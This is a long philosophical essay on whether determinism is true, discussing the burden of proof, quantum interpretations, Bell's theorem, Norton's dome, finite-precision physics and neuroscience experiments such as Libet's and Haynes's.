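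According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fatema Amijee argues more ambitiously that anyone trying to explain why something is so must assume that every fact has an explanation, at least until they discover one that does not. Since such inquiry is valuable in itself and we cannot rationally give it up, she concludes that we are committed to the principle of sufficient reason. But to look for the explanation of a particular fact, it seems enough to think that there may well be one. A doctor can investigate a patient's headaches without assuming that every headache has an explanation.

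Researchers don't treat every fact as needing an explanation. The same encyclopedia entry describes a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random. The monkey is just as likely to type a particular meaningless string as "I want a banana", but only the sentence would surprise us and make us look for an explanation. Looking for explanations selectively is sensible if most events can be explained. It doesn't require that all events can be explained, or that every explanation is deterministic.

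Probabilistic laws can explain things too. If both parents carry one copy of a gene for a recessive disease, each of their children has a 25 percent chance of inheriting two copies and developing it. This explains why the disease appears in the family, and why about a quarter of the children in a large group of such families have it, but not why one child has it and her brother does not. There may be a further cause, and geneticists have good reason to look for one. If they found none, the 25 percent law would still be a real discovery.

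Someone who accepts the principle of sufficient reason will insist that the difference between the two children needs a complete explanation. This demand is consistent, but science can go on without meeting it. According to Vihvelin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is no longer plausible that determinism is the working hypothesis of science or that rejecting it means being against science. Even when Blanshard was writing, not all scientists assumed determinism. He names Heisenberg, Eddington and Born among those who had given it up, and Planck and Einstein among those who had kept it.

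Stevenson calls determinism "at best a regulative ideal for science", something to approach but never reach. This seems a fair description of its role in research. Scientists can follow Blanshard's recommendation and look for ever more complete explanations without believing that the explanations will ever be complete.

### The burden of proof between compatibilists and incompatibilists

Philosophers of free will do argue about who has the burden of proof, but usually about whether free will is compatible with determinism. Many of them think that compatibilists have to show how the two can coexist. Laura Ekstrom, for example, writes that a compatibilist "needs a positive argument in favor of the compatibility thesis". In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003), William Lycan maintains the opposite. His main argument is roughly:

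1. Anyone who claims that something is impossible, when it is not obviously impossible, owes us an argument.
2. Incompatibilists claim that free will in a deterministic world is impossible.
3. It is not obviously impossible.
4. So incompatibilists owe us an argument.

*Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2007), by Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues, adds that incompatibilist theories are more demanding than compatibilist ones, and illustrates this with two philosophers, Hal and Dave. Hal thinks that an action is an event that a person's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Dave agrees but adds that these beliefs and desires cannot be physical. Dave's theory is not necessarily less likely to be true, but he needs to give a reason for the extra condition. Incompatibilists likewise should give a reason for requiring indeterminism. Many have appealed to common sense, and Robert Kane thinks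 that ordinary people are naturally incompatibilists until philosophers talk them out of it. But the paper's surveys suggest that incompatibilism is less intuitive to non-philosophers than its supporters have claimed.

Lycan's first premise is reasonable, but it settles only which side should argue first. For about two thousand years, it was not obvious that some angles cannot be divided into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. Anyone who thought this had to give an argument, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel gave one. Incompatibilists have likewise given the consequence argument, so compatibilists now have to say what is wrong with it, as Lewis tried to do.

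Lycan later defended compatibilism as part of a general defense of common sense, following the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought we should trust our firmest ordinary beliefs over philosophical arguments against them. Bergmann (2022), in *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism*, shares Lycan's respect for common sense but argues that this defense of compatibilism fails. He thinks people who trust common sense can plausibly place the burden of proof on compatibilists. Lycan responded in *Replies to Bergmann and Conee* (2022). The disagreement depends partly on whether common sense includes only the belief that we have choices, which a compatibilist can accept, or also the belief that our choices are open given exactly the same past, which she would have to explain away.

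Vihvelin divides the burden of proof differently. She thinks both sides have to show that free will is possible, and incompatibilists must also show that it never occurs in a deterministic world. So once free will is known to be possible, compatibilists need only show that the arguments against them fail. *Whose argumentative burden, which incompatibilist arguments?* disputes this. Even on Vihvelin's view, the failure of every known argument for incompatibilism would not prove compatibilism, just as the failure of every known account of libertarian free will does not prove that there is none.

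None of these philosophers defends a presumption that determinism is *true*. If Lycan is right, we may presume that free will could exist in a deterministic world, and if Bergmann is right, we may presume that determinism would rule out free will. Either presumption leaves open whether determinism is true.

Lycan's first premise counts against people who treat determinism as a necessary truth. An undetermined event is not obviously impossible, so Ross needs an argument that there could not be one. Determinism isn't obviously impossible either. The premise allows us to regard both as possible until someone shows otherwise, but it gives us no reason to believe that determinism is true or that undetermined events occur.

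### Free will as a rival default

If people are entitled to their firmest ordinary beliefs until someone challenges them, belief in free will has a better claim to be the default than determinism. Vihvelin describes the belief in free will as so entrenched in daily life that we can hardly take seriously the thought that it is mistaken. We rely on it when we deliberate, make plans and regret foolish choices. She adds that determinism is not part of common sense.

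*Free Will and External Reality* compares doubts about free will with doubts about whether there is a world outside our minds. It aims to defend, somewhat in Moore's manner, a picture of the world that includes the open alternatives libertarians require. If this defence succeeded, we could presume that determinism is false. But our ordinary confidence extends much less clearly to these alternatives than to the existence of an external world. A woman choosing a university course is sure that she has several options, but she has probably never considered whether she could choose differently if every particle in the universe were in exactly the same state.

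Skeptics have also challenged the more ordinary belief, so its defenders have to answer them. Even if they cannot, determinism does not become the default, because losing a reason to doubt it does not provide evidence for it.

### Suspending judgment

Exactly one of determinism and indeterminism is true, but a person who does not believe one need not believe the other. The number of stars in our galaxy is either odd or even, and nobody should have an opinion about which. Someone who sees no good reason to believe determinism can likewise suspend judgment about it, whether she is a compatibilist, an incompatibilist or a skeptic like Pereboom.

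Someone can suspend judgment without thinking that both sides are equally likely. Ines, who gave determinism a probability of 0.3, thinks it is probably false but is far from certain. A physicist who suspends judgment can still look for a hidden cause as persistently as Blanshard would like, and accept it if she finds one.

Stevenson argues that determinism is unverifiable, because nobody could have a total description of the world or a complete list of its laws. If he is right, people who want conclusive proof will have to suspend judgment permanently. But evidence can make a claim more or less probable without proving it. A long series of successful deterministic theories, each explaining what had looked like chance in the last, would be a reason to think determinism is true. If the most successful theories kept turning out to be irreducibly probabilistic, that would be a reason to think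 it false.

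## Does physics show that the world is deterministic?

In the nineteenth century, physics seemed to be good evidence for determinism. Newton's laws predicted the movements of the planets very accurately, and many scientists expected similar laws to cover everything else. Anscombe thought this success had misled people. *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (Gisin, 2018) quotes her remark that it was "mere obligingness on the part of the solar system" to have had such a peaceful history.

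In the 1920s, quantum mechanics replaced Newton's mechanics as the theory of atoms and smaller particles. Whether quantum mechanics is deterministic depends on its interpretation, though many people believe that it refuted determinism.

### Quantum mechanics and its interpretations

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wave function, a mathematical object from which one can calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Suppose an electron can travel along either of two paths, with a detector at the end of each. Its wave function then has two parts:

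ψ = a (electron on the left path) + b (electron on the right path).

The Schrödinger equation describes how the wave function changes over time. As *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) notes, this equation is deterministic, whereas the Born rule gives only probabilities. For example, if a and b are the amplitudes for detection on the left and right, the left detector will click with probability |a|² and the right one with probability |b|². If a and b are both 1/√2, each probability is one half.

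It is hard to see how both can be true of the same world. Detectors consist of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation should apply to them too. But it produces a wave function with one part in which the left detector has clicked and another in which the right one has. In practice, we always find that just one has clicked. This is the measurement problem, and there are three main kinds of solution.

According to collapse theories, one part of the wave function disappears at random, so if any of these theories is true, determinism is false. On the Copenhagen interpretation, once the standard view, this happens when someone makes a measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "measurement" is not a well-defined physical process and seems out of place in a basic law of nature. In 1986, Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed that collapses happen spontaneously. These collapses are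 extremely rare for a single particle, but a detector contains so many particles that one of them triggers a collapse almost immediately.

David Bohm's 1952 theory is deterministic. The electron always has a definite position, and a second equation, the guidance equation, describes how the wave function steers it. Its exact starting position determines which detector clicks. We cannot know that position precisely enough to predict the result, so we use probabilities, much as we do for a coin toss.

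The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett introduced in 1957, keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds nothing. Both detectors click, but in different branches of the universe, each with its own version of the observer. This is deterministic too, since the wave function is the whole physical story and nothing ever interrupts its development. (Strictly speaking, mathematicians have proved that the Schrödinger equation is deterministic only for certain kinds of systems, including most realistic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Determinism* mentions an exception that the philosopher John Norton found.)

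These theories agree about the results of ordinary experiments. Bohm showed that his theory matches the standard predictions as long as the particles' starting positions have the right statistical distribution. The predictions of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's theory differ slightly from the standard ones in special situations, so experiments could in principle refute it.

Bohm's theory, collapse theories and many worlds all have well-known problems. Esfeld (2019), in *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, favors Bohm's theory and objects that collapse theorists have to add constants to the Schrödinger equation by hand. The philosopher David Wallace objects that Bohm's theory cannot yet replace the quantum field theories of the Standard Model, which is physicists' best account of particles and most of the forces between them. John Bell extended Bohm's approach to field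 theories, but his version is probabilistic. Esfeld maintains that a theory of particles alone can deal with the Standard Model. Critics of many worlds say that it does not explain why we see only one result. Its supporters answer that we should expect to see only one, because the observer in each branch does.

### What does Bell's theorem exclude?

Bohm's theory is a hidden-variable theory, which adds facts that the wave function leaves out. It is deterministic and matches quantum mechanics, although the mathematician John von Neumann had argued in 1932 that no hidden-variable theory could do both. People now more often cite Bell's theorem of 1964 to support the same claim.

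Suppose a source sends pairs of particles to two distant laboratories. Each laboratory measures its particle's spin along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart, and gets the result "up" or "down". For pairs in a certain quantum state, quantum mechanics predicts that the laboratories will always get opposite results if they choose the same direction. If they choose different directions, they will get opposite results a quarter of the time. Bell's reasoning can be put as follows:

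1. Assume that a result in one laboratory does not depend on what happens in the other (locality).
2. The results are always opposite when the directions are the same. If locality holds, each particle must therefore have left the source with a fixed answer for every direction.
3. There are three directions and only two possible answers, so the first particle has the same answer for at least two directions.
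4. The second particle's answers are the reverse of the first's. So for at least one of the three pairs of different directions, the laboratories will get opposite results.
5. If the choice of directions is independent of the particles' answers, the laboratories should get opposite results at least a third of the time when they choose different directions.

A quarter is less than a third, and experiments of this type agree with quantum mechanics. So at least one of Bell's assumptions is false.

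Determinism is not one of these assumptions. The fixed answers in step 2 follow from locality and the perfect match between the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem*, a 1969 inequality removes the need for the perfect match. Versions of the theorem that use this inequality also apply to local theories with probabilistic laws, so giving up determinism would not be enough to save locality.

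Determinists can accept the experimental results in several ways. In Bohm's theory, what happens to one particle can immediately affect another far away, so locality is false. Many-worlds theorists deny that each measurement has a single result, which the argument assumes. Superdeterminists deny that the choice of directions is independent of the particles' hidden properties. Many physicists dislike superdeterminism because experiments normally rely on such independence. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) proposes a deterministic theory meant to explain the results without influences at a distance, while leaving the experimenters' choices free.

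Physicists sometimes say that Bell experiments produce "absolute randomness", meaning that if nobody can send signals faster than light, nobody can predict the results better than quantum mechanics does. Myrvold, Genovese and Shimony (2024), in *Notes to Bell's Theorem*, warn that randomness in this sense is compatible with determinism. This limit on prediction would hold even if Bohm's theory were correct and the results were settled in advance.

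### A ball that starts to roll for no reason

Even Newton's mechanics does not clearly imply determinism. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, defends a simple counterexample. A ball, which we treat as a point with one unit of mass, sits at rest exactly at the top of a perfectly smooth and rigid dome. Let r be the distance from the top, measured along the surface, h the vertical drop at that distance, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The dome has the shape

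h = 2r^(3/2) / 3g.

The force pulling the ball along the surface is g times the slope, dh/dr, which works out as √r. By Newton's second law, this equals the ball's acceleration:

d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution is that r is always 0, so the ball stays where it is. But for any time T, there is another:

r = 0 until time T, and r = (t − T)⁴/144 afterward.

Differentiating the second expression twice gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of (t − T)⁴/144. So Newton's second law also allows the ball to sit still for any length of time and then roll off in any direction.

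Norton argues that the ball's motion does not violate Newton's first law, which says that a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. At time T the ball is still at the top, where there is no net force and no acceleration. At every later moment, it is away from the top and a force is acting on it. There is no first moment of motion for which to seek a cause, because T is the last moment of rest and there is always another moment between T and any later one.

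He also describes a way to make the motion seem less strange, which is to consider a ball rolled up from the rim with just enough speed to come to rest at the top. On this dome, the ball gets there in a finite time. Newton's laws allow any such motion to happen in reverse, and in reverse the ball rests at the top and then rolls down. On a hemisphere, the ball would take forever to reach the top, so reversing its motion does not produce a ball that rests there and then starts to roll.

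The laws do not even give probabilities for when the ball will move. We cannot assign the same probability to every second of an infinite future, because the total would exceed 1 if that probability were above zero, and the ball would never move if it were zero. We could assume that as long as the ball has not moved, it has a constant chance of moving in the next second, as a radioactive atom has of decaying, but nothing about the dome determines that chance.

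Some critics respond that Newton's three laws are incomplete. Alexandre Korolev suggests that physicists tacitly assume a further mathematical condition, the Lipschitz condition, which would guarantee a unique solution. Roughly, it limits how sharply the force can change from one place to the next, and the force on the dome exceeds this limit at the top. Norton replies that the condition may be too strong, since some systems that violate it could still have only one possible future. He adds that for most of the theory's history, Newton's followers took the three laws to define it. Adding "determinism is true" as a fourth law would not help, because it would not specify which of the possible motions occurs.

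Others object to the dome itself. Its curvature is infinite at the top, and Korolev points out that if the surface gave way even slightly under the ball, it would lose the shape the example needs. Quantum mechanics also rules out placing a ball exactly at the top and exactly at rest. Norton answers that physics textbooks use equally unrealistic objects, such as tables with perfectly sharp edges, and that the example is about what Newton's theory implies.

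This is a good defense of a limited claim. The dome undermines the argument that determinism must be true of large objects because Newton's laws describe them so well. But nobody could build such a dome, so it gives us no reason to think that anything in our world starts moving this way. Newton's laws also don't determine what happens when three point particles collide at the same moment. In 1992, Zhihong Xia proved that five bodies can interact through gravity in a way that sends some of them infinitely far away in a finite time. In reverse, a body would arrive from infinitely far away, and nobody could predict this from the earlier state of the world.

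Einstein's theories have mixed implications for determinism. In Newtonian physics, an object can arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time. Special relativity rules this out because nothing can travel faster than light. General relativity, however, seems to allow naked singularities, places where its equations break down and from which anything might emerge. Physicists have tried to prove that naked singularities never form, but they have not yet found a general proof.

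### Do physical quantities have exact values?

Newtonian determinism also requires objects to have perfectly exact positions and speeds. Gisin doubts that they do, and explains why this matters with a simple chaotic system. Its state is a number between 0 and 1 in binary notation, for example 0.1011. At each step, the number doubles and loses anything before the point, so all its digits move one place to the left:

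0.1011… → 0.011… → 0.11…

Suppose a first digit of 0 means rain and 1 means sunshine. The weather after a billion steps then depends on a digit about a billion places into the initial number. Gisin asks whether this digit exists at all, not whether anyone could measure it.

Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, call the assumption that it is the principle of infinite precision. Their case against it, which develops Gisin's, is roughly:

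1. Almost every real number has an endless series of digits with no pattern, so it contains infinite information.
2. A finite region of space can contain only finite information.
3. So an object's position is not a real number with all its digits already fixed.
4. In a chaotic system, what happens later depends on digits that are not yet fixed.
5. So the present state and the laws do not settle everything that happens later.

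The main support for premise 2 is that storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place would create a black hole.

Gisin and Del Santo keep Newton's equations and all their testable predictions. They consider using only fractions, but the digits of a fraction are fixed too, and a square with sides of length 1 could not exist because its diagonal, √2, is not a fraction. They prefer what they call finite information quantities. The first digits of such a quantity are definite, while distant ones have only a tendency to turn out as 0 or 1 and become definite with time. *Indeterminism, causality and information* (2020) describes how these quantities introduce randomness while always keeping the amount of information finite.

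Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Plausibly, nobody could store endless information in a marble and get it back out, but a determinist can say that a marble may have an exact position without storing information in that sense. The limit on storage also comes from modern physics, which makes it an odd basis for interpreting Newton's physics. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) sets out a version of Gisin's argument but finds several other common physical arguments against real numbers mistaken or incomplete. Del Santo and Gisin admit that they also need to explain how indefinite digits become definite, which resembles the measurement problem in quantum mechanics.

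But Gisin also draws a more modest conclusion that does not depend on premise 2. If both versions of classical mechanics make the same predictions, the success of those predictions supports them equally. He also thinks that any indeterministic theory can be made deterministic by adding hidden variables, as if every random outcome had been fixed at the Big Bang and kept hidden until it occurred. In his view, physicists have done this to classical mechanics by using real numbers, while most of them reject Bohm's hidden positions in quantum mechanics.

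### Is there evidence either way?

Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, uses the same doubling rule to show how hard it is to settle the question with evidence. If you pick the initial number at random and record only the first digit at each step, the series has exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. Someone who saw only the series could not tell whether a deterministic rule or pure chance had produced it. Nolland argues that both deterministic and indeterministic models are always available for whatever we have observed, and thinks we can even remain agnostic about whether the distinction corresponds to anything fundamental in reality.

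Closer observation can still help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ball bouncing around a billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. If we check every thirty seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in, the record will look random, but it won't if we check every tenth of a second which two-centimeter square it is in. Nolland accepts that better observations can rule out particular models, but others will remain, though some of those are hardly credible. One can describe any random process as deterministic by defining its initial state as a list of everything that will ever happen, but this explains nothing. So evidence might never prove determinism or indeterminism, yet one of them could still belong to a much better theory.

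Some people think that physics already counts strongly against determinism. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in a passage that Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, quotes, refers to "the inherent indeterminacy of physical systems". The case for this view has several parts:

- No experiment has ever detected the hidden variables that would make quantum mechanics deterministic.
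- According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle never has an exact position and an exact momentum at once, so there is no exact state from which the future could follow.
- The early universe could not have contained enough information to settle everything since, down to the invention of the iPhone.
- Chaos can make tiny differences matter. In some computer simulations of three black holes, the outcome depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which many physicists regard as the smallest meaningful distance.

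On this view, everything is slightly indefinite all the time, not just when a random event interrupts an otherwise deterministic world. In chaotic systems, this indefiniteness leaves the large-scale future open.

These points are much less persuasive to someone who takes Bohm's theory or many worlds seriously. Bohm's theory implies that we will never detect the particles' exact positions directly, so our failure to detect them is not evidence against it. Its supporters interpret the uncertainty principle as a limit on what we can know. Many-worlds theorists can agree that particles lack exact positions, because in their theory the wave function is what determines the future. The point about the early universe has the same weakness as Gisin's second premise. Chaos makes small differences matter, but it does not show that the initial state was indefinite. These arguments do establish that determinism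 is not a *result* of physics. Even the physicist Henri Poincaré, who relied on determinism as a working assumption, wrote that "we are determinists voluntarily".

Balaguer thinks there is no good evidence for or against determinism. In The MIT Press Reader's *Why the Classical Argument Against Free Will Is a Failure*, he writes that Einstein expected physicists to find deterministic laws beneath quantum mechanics, while Heisenberg and Bohr thought there was nothing beneath it. Nobody has settled that dispute, although future physicists might. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) also finds no compelling reason to suppose that determinism is true or false.

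Esfeld argues that we have reason to prefer deterministic laws, because a law that specifies exactly what will happen is more informative than one that gives only probabilities, and he thinks it is usually simpler too. He concludes that random-looking results never justify believing in indeterminism, because there may always be a deterministic law behind them. Like Blanshard's argument, this is a reason to look for such a law but not evidence that one exists. Esfeld allows that the best theory may turn out to be indeterministic, if it is simple enough to make up for being less informative.

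Balaguer seems right that physics has not settled the matter, but people can reasonably lean either way. Someone who finds the many-worlds interpretation convincing should give determinism a much higher probability than Ines's 0.3, and someone who favors spontaneous collapse should give it a much lower one. Neither should be very confident, because physicists have not yet combined quantum mechanics and general relativity into a single theory, and the theory that replaces them may be hard to interpret too.

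### Would deterministic physics rule out free will?

If Bohm's theory is true, the movements of every physical body have been settled since the beginning of the universe. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) sets out the usual worry that nothing we do would then be up to us. Esfeld argues that deterministic physics would have no such implication:

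1. The physical world consists of particles and the changing distances between them.
2. The laws of physics are the simplest and most informative summary of how all the particles move over the whole history of the universe.
3. The movements that people choose to make are part of that history.
4. So the laws depend partly on what people do and cannot force them to do it.

A map of the paths that walkers have worn across a field may be perfectly accurate, but it did not make anyone walk where they did.

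The consequence argument assumes that we have no control over the laws or the distant past. Esfeld's answer is unusual because he questions the assumption about the past. He thinks quantities such as mass and the wave function belong to the summary too, so their values at the beginning of the universe depend on everything that happens later. If van Inwagen's judge had raised his hand, the best summary would have included a slightly different initial wave function, while the laws could have stayed the same.

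Many people will find it incredible that a fact about the beginning of the universe could depend on a judge's decision billions of years later. Esfeld can reply that it is a fact about how best to describe the universe, and that the judge does not change the past. But this reply works only if laws and wave functions are only parts of a summary. Philosophers who think that laws *make* things happen will reject his second premise, and physics alone cannot prove them wrong.

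Esfeld also argues that if universal laws did threaten free will, probabilistic ones would be just as threatening, because we cannot change the probabilities either. This is a problem for Mitchell, who thinks that indeterministic physics leaves options open and that living things decide among them. Goff objects that truly free choices would not follow the probabilities physics gives, an objection similar to Pereboom's against agent causation. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a response to a 2025 defense of libertarian free will by Mitchell and Henry Potter, does not challenge the physics either. Its objection is close to Hobart's, that a choice is ours only to the extent that our character and desires determine it.

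Goff's own solution is that the laws of physics may hold only when nothing else interferes. They would then describe what particles do if no other kind of cause is at work, as a train timetable gives arrival times if nothing delays the trains. On this view, the laws could be deterministic even if the world is not, because something else, such as a person's decision, might sometimes affect what happens. To infer determinism from deterministic laws, one would also have to show that nothing else ever interferes. Goff regards whether anything does as a question for brain research.

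## Could human decisions be determined even if physics is not?

Many people who say they believe in determinism would not give it up if an electron moved at random, because they mean that human decisions are determined, or so nearly determined that the difference does not matter for free will. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) calls this view near-determinism and lists other names for it, including "almost causal determinism" (Fischer and Ravizza), "neural-level determinism" (Pereboom) and "hard-enough determinism" (Caruso).

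Near-determinism is a much weaker claim than step 4, and it could be true even if quantum events are random. But it needs its own evidence, which has to come mainly from studying the brain.

### Six weaker theses

In *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, Balaguer (2009) distinguishes three theses narrower than determinism, each with a strict and a "virtual" form. An event is virtually determined if earlier circumstances and the laws made it overwhelmingly likely.

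| Subject | Strict form | Virtual form |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale events | All of them are determined. | In every large-scale situation, one outcome is overwhelmingly likely. |
| Neural events | All of them are determined. | In every case, one neural outcome is overwhelmingly likely. |
| Torn decisions | All of them are determined. | In every torn decision, the person is overwhelmingly likely to choose one particular option. |

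Balaguer assumes that decisions are events in the brain, so each thesis implies the one below it. None of them implies determinism.

Any of the six theses would rule out the libertarian freedom that Balaguer describes, because that freedom requires some torn decisions to have roughly even odds at the moment of choice. Ralph would not have had this freedom if something in his brain had already made it 99.99 percent likely that he would order chocolate pie. The theses about torn decisions leave open whether other decisions are undetermined, but Balaguer thinks, in *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*, that if no torn decisions are free in the libertarian sense, then very probably no decisions are. A libertarian who requires only some chance of choosing differently, however small, could accept the virtual theses.

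It is hard to hold that all large-scale events are determined, or nearly so, if some quantum events are random. Anscombe's bomb is set off by a Geiger counter, so if radioactive decay is random, the chance that the bomb will explode may be far from both 0 and 1. Someone who accepts quantum randomness but thinks human decisions are still determined, or nearly so, therefore has to argue that nothing in the brain amplifies quantum events as a Geiger counter does.

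### The evidence of everyday life

The philosopher Ted Honderich argues for determinism from ordinary experience. In a passage that Balaguer quotes, he writes that he has never known an event to lack an explanation, and that no spoon has "mysteriously levitated at breakfast". By an explanation he means an account of why the event had to happen. He leaves out choices, because they are what the dispute is about, and generalizes from everything else.

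Balaguer replies that we constantly encounter events that, for all we know, are undetermined. For example, two children are exposed to chickenpox and only one falls ill, or a car runs out of gas after 314 miles rather than 314.0001. Hidden factors may have determined these results, but Honderich needs evidence that they did. Determinists used to argue that large things must behave deterministically because their small parts do, but nobody can argue this way while granting that the small parts may behave randomly.

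The fact that spoons don't levitate is also weak evidence for determinism, because probabilistic laws would make levitation so improbable that we should never expect to see it. It does suggest that some large objects behave almost deterministically, but brains may be more like chaotic systems, such as the weather, than like spoons.

Honderich's second argument is about the brain. He maintains that every type of mental event occurs together with some type of neural event, and that neural events have ordinary physical causes. Balaguer accepts both claims for the sake of argument and points out that neither implies determinism, because ordinary physical causes may be probabilistic. Honderich answers that neuroscientists understand a cause as something that necessitates its effect.

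Neuroscientists describe some of the brain's basic processes as probabilistic. Balaguer quotes a textbook by Peter Dayan and Laurence Abbott, according to which a neuron does not always release the chemical that passes a signal on when an electrical signal reaches its end. Sometimes the neuron releases the chemical without any signal. The same stimulus also produces a different sequence of signals each time.

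Such descriptions don't prove that the processes are truly random, since scientists also use probabilities when they don't know all the causes. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist whom Balaguer consulted, told him that nobody yet knew how much of the variation comes from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules. If it all comes from jostling that is deterministic, the brain could be both noisy and deterministic.

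### Does randomness average out?

In a 2022 passage that Potter and colleagues quote, Derk Pereboom describes how the brain could be almost deterministic even if the particles in it are not. Small-scale indeterminacies could be arranged with so much redundancy that "at the neural level, indeterminacy all but vanishes". For a person to have a significant chance of deciding differently, the brain would need a mechanism that amplifies tiny random events, as a Geiger counter does.

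This is plausible because large numbers of random events often produce a stable total. Suppose a million tiny events in someone's brain each push her toward one of two options, with equal chances, and the option with more pushes wins. Each option will almost certainly get between 49.8 and 50.2 percent of the pushes. But the winner is still as unpredictable as a coin toss, because a lead of one push is enough to win.

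But if each push is slightly biased, with a 50.2 percent chance of favoring the first option, that option will win more than 99.99 percent of the time. Averaging can therefore turn a tiny bias into near certainty, but it cannot make a perfectly balanced decision predictable. Someone who feels torn may have a bias she is unaware of, so her feeling does not show that her brain is balanced.

Real neurons are more complicated than this example because they influence one another. If their random variations tend to go in the same direction, they will not cancel out as well as independent coin tosses do. Pereboom's description may fit most decisions, but only examining the brain could show whether it fits all of them.

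Potter and colleagues find little evidence that a single quantum event can generally change whether a neuron fires, or that decisions in mammals generally depend on whether a single neuron fires once. Brains often seem to be organized so that such details do not matter. But Potter and colleagues think that a great many small uncertainties together could still affect what a person does.

### How long do quantum states last in the brain?

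Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a neuron could remain in a superposition, a quantum state that combines firing and not firing. He was arguing against Roger Penrose's idea that microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, work as quantum computers and that consciousness depends on them.

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions pass through its outer membrane. In a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be both inside and outside the cell, at places about ten nanometers apart. A collision with another ion or a water molecule would be enough to destroy an ion's superposition, because the effect of the collision depends on where the ion is. This process is called decoherence. If N ions are in superposition and each has Λ such collisions per second, the neuron's superposition lasts about

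τ = 1/(NΛ) seconds.

Tegmark estimates that a superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a neuron and about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. Even if only one ion crossed the neuron's membrane, the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A neuron takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to fire, so the superposition would disappear long before it could play any part in the brain's computations.

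Balaguer argues that Tegmark's calculation rules out only long-lasting superpositions of large parts of the brain, though some people have taken it to show that quantum randomness cannot affect decisions. A random event on a much smaller scale might still settle whether a neuron fires, and the firing of that neuron or a group of neurons might settle which option a person chooses. Balaguer's kind of libertarian freedom would require the random event to be part of the decision, not something that happened before it. He claims only that Tegmark has not shown that the brain doesn't work this way.

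Tegmark's own discussion supports this reply. He imagines someone who silently counts to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. If the brain's processes lead toward a superposition of smiling and frowning, decoherence destroys it as it forms, leaving one or the other, each with a probability of one half in his example. He adds that a computer model of the brain may need a random number generator to imitate this apparent randomness.

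Decoherence explains why we never observe someone both smiling and frowning, but not why she smiles on a particular occasion. Even very fast decoherence does not determine which of the two we observe. Whether anything does depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Tegmark's view that the randomness is only apparent follows from his assumption that the Schrödinger equation always holds, as in the many-worlds interpretation, and not from the speed of decoherence.

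### Libet's clock

In the 1960s, researchers found that a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, the readiness potential, precedes voluntary movements. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet later compared its timing with when people become aware of intending to move. In his experiment, participants watched a fast clock, flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it, and noted the clock's position when they first felt the urge (Balaguer, 2019, *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*).

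The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported urge, so participants became aware of the urge only about 150 to 200 milliseconds before they moved. Many people concluded that the brain decides first and that conscious choice comes too late to matter. Libet himself still thought free will was possible. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), he thought people could still consciously veto a movement that had begun unconsciously.

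Balaguer replies that nobody knows what the readiness potential does. It might help cause a decision to happen when it does, without affecting which option the person chooses. Libet's experiment could not test this, because his participants had only one movement to make and chose when to make it.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential may reflect constant, partly random fluctuations in brain activity rather than preparation to move. On their account, a person with no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another moves when this activity crosses a threshold. Because the activity has usually been rising just before it crosses, averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement will show a gradual build-up, even if the brain did not start preparing half a second before the movement.

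Some evidence supports accounts of this type. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018) reports that people are more likely to start a movement when the brain regions that control movement are more excitable. *The performance of mind* (2026) adds that Libet's participants had consciously agreed to move before any readiness potential began, and argues that only their awareness of the exact time comes late.

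Schurger's account makes Libet's results much weaker evidence that an unconscious decision had already fixed when people would move, but it does not show that they moved freely. As *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) points out, if a random fluctuation fixes when someone moves, it is unclear what her conscious decision to move *now* contributes. And the fluctuations may be deterministic, even if they look random in the recordings.

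### Predicting the left or right button

A later experiment by John-Dylan Haynes is harder for Balaguer to answer because it was about *which* option people chose. Participants in a brain scanner decided when to press a button and whether to press the left or right one. To mark when they decided, they noted which letter was on a screen at that moment. Activity in two brain regions predicted their choice seven to ten seconds before they reported making it.

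The predictions were right at most about 60 percent of the time, and guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time. Balaguer suggests that perhaps a fifth of the participants had unconsciously formed a plan in advance, although they were trying not to. If the scanner identified all of these plans and the predictions for everyone else were no better than guesses, the success rate would be

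0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

He supports this explanation by noting that both regions help to form and store plans. The early activity also seems unlikely to have been the decision itself, since people can decide in less than half a second.

But the same figure would result if a slight unconscious tendency made each participant 60 percent likely to choose a particular button. Their choices would then be undetermined but lack the even odds that Balaguer's conception of free will requires. He could fairly reply that a result about pressing buttons may not apply to every torn decision, but then the experiment doesn't support his view either.

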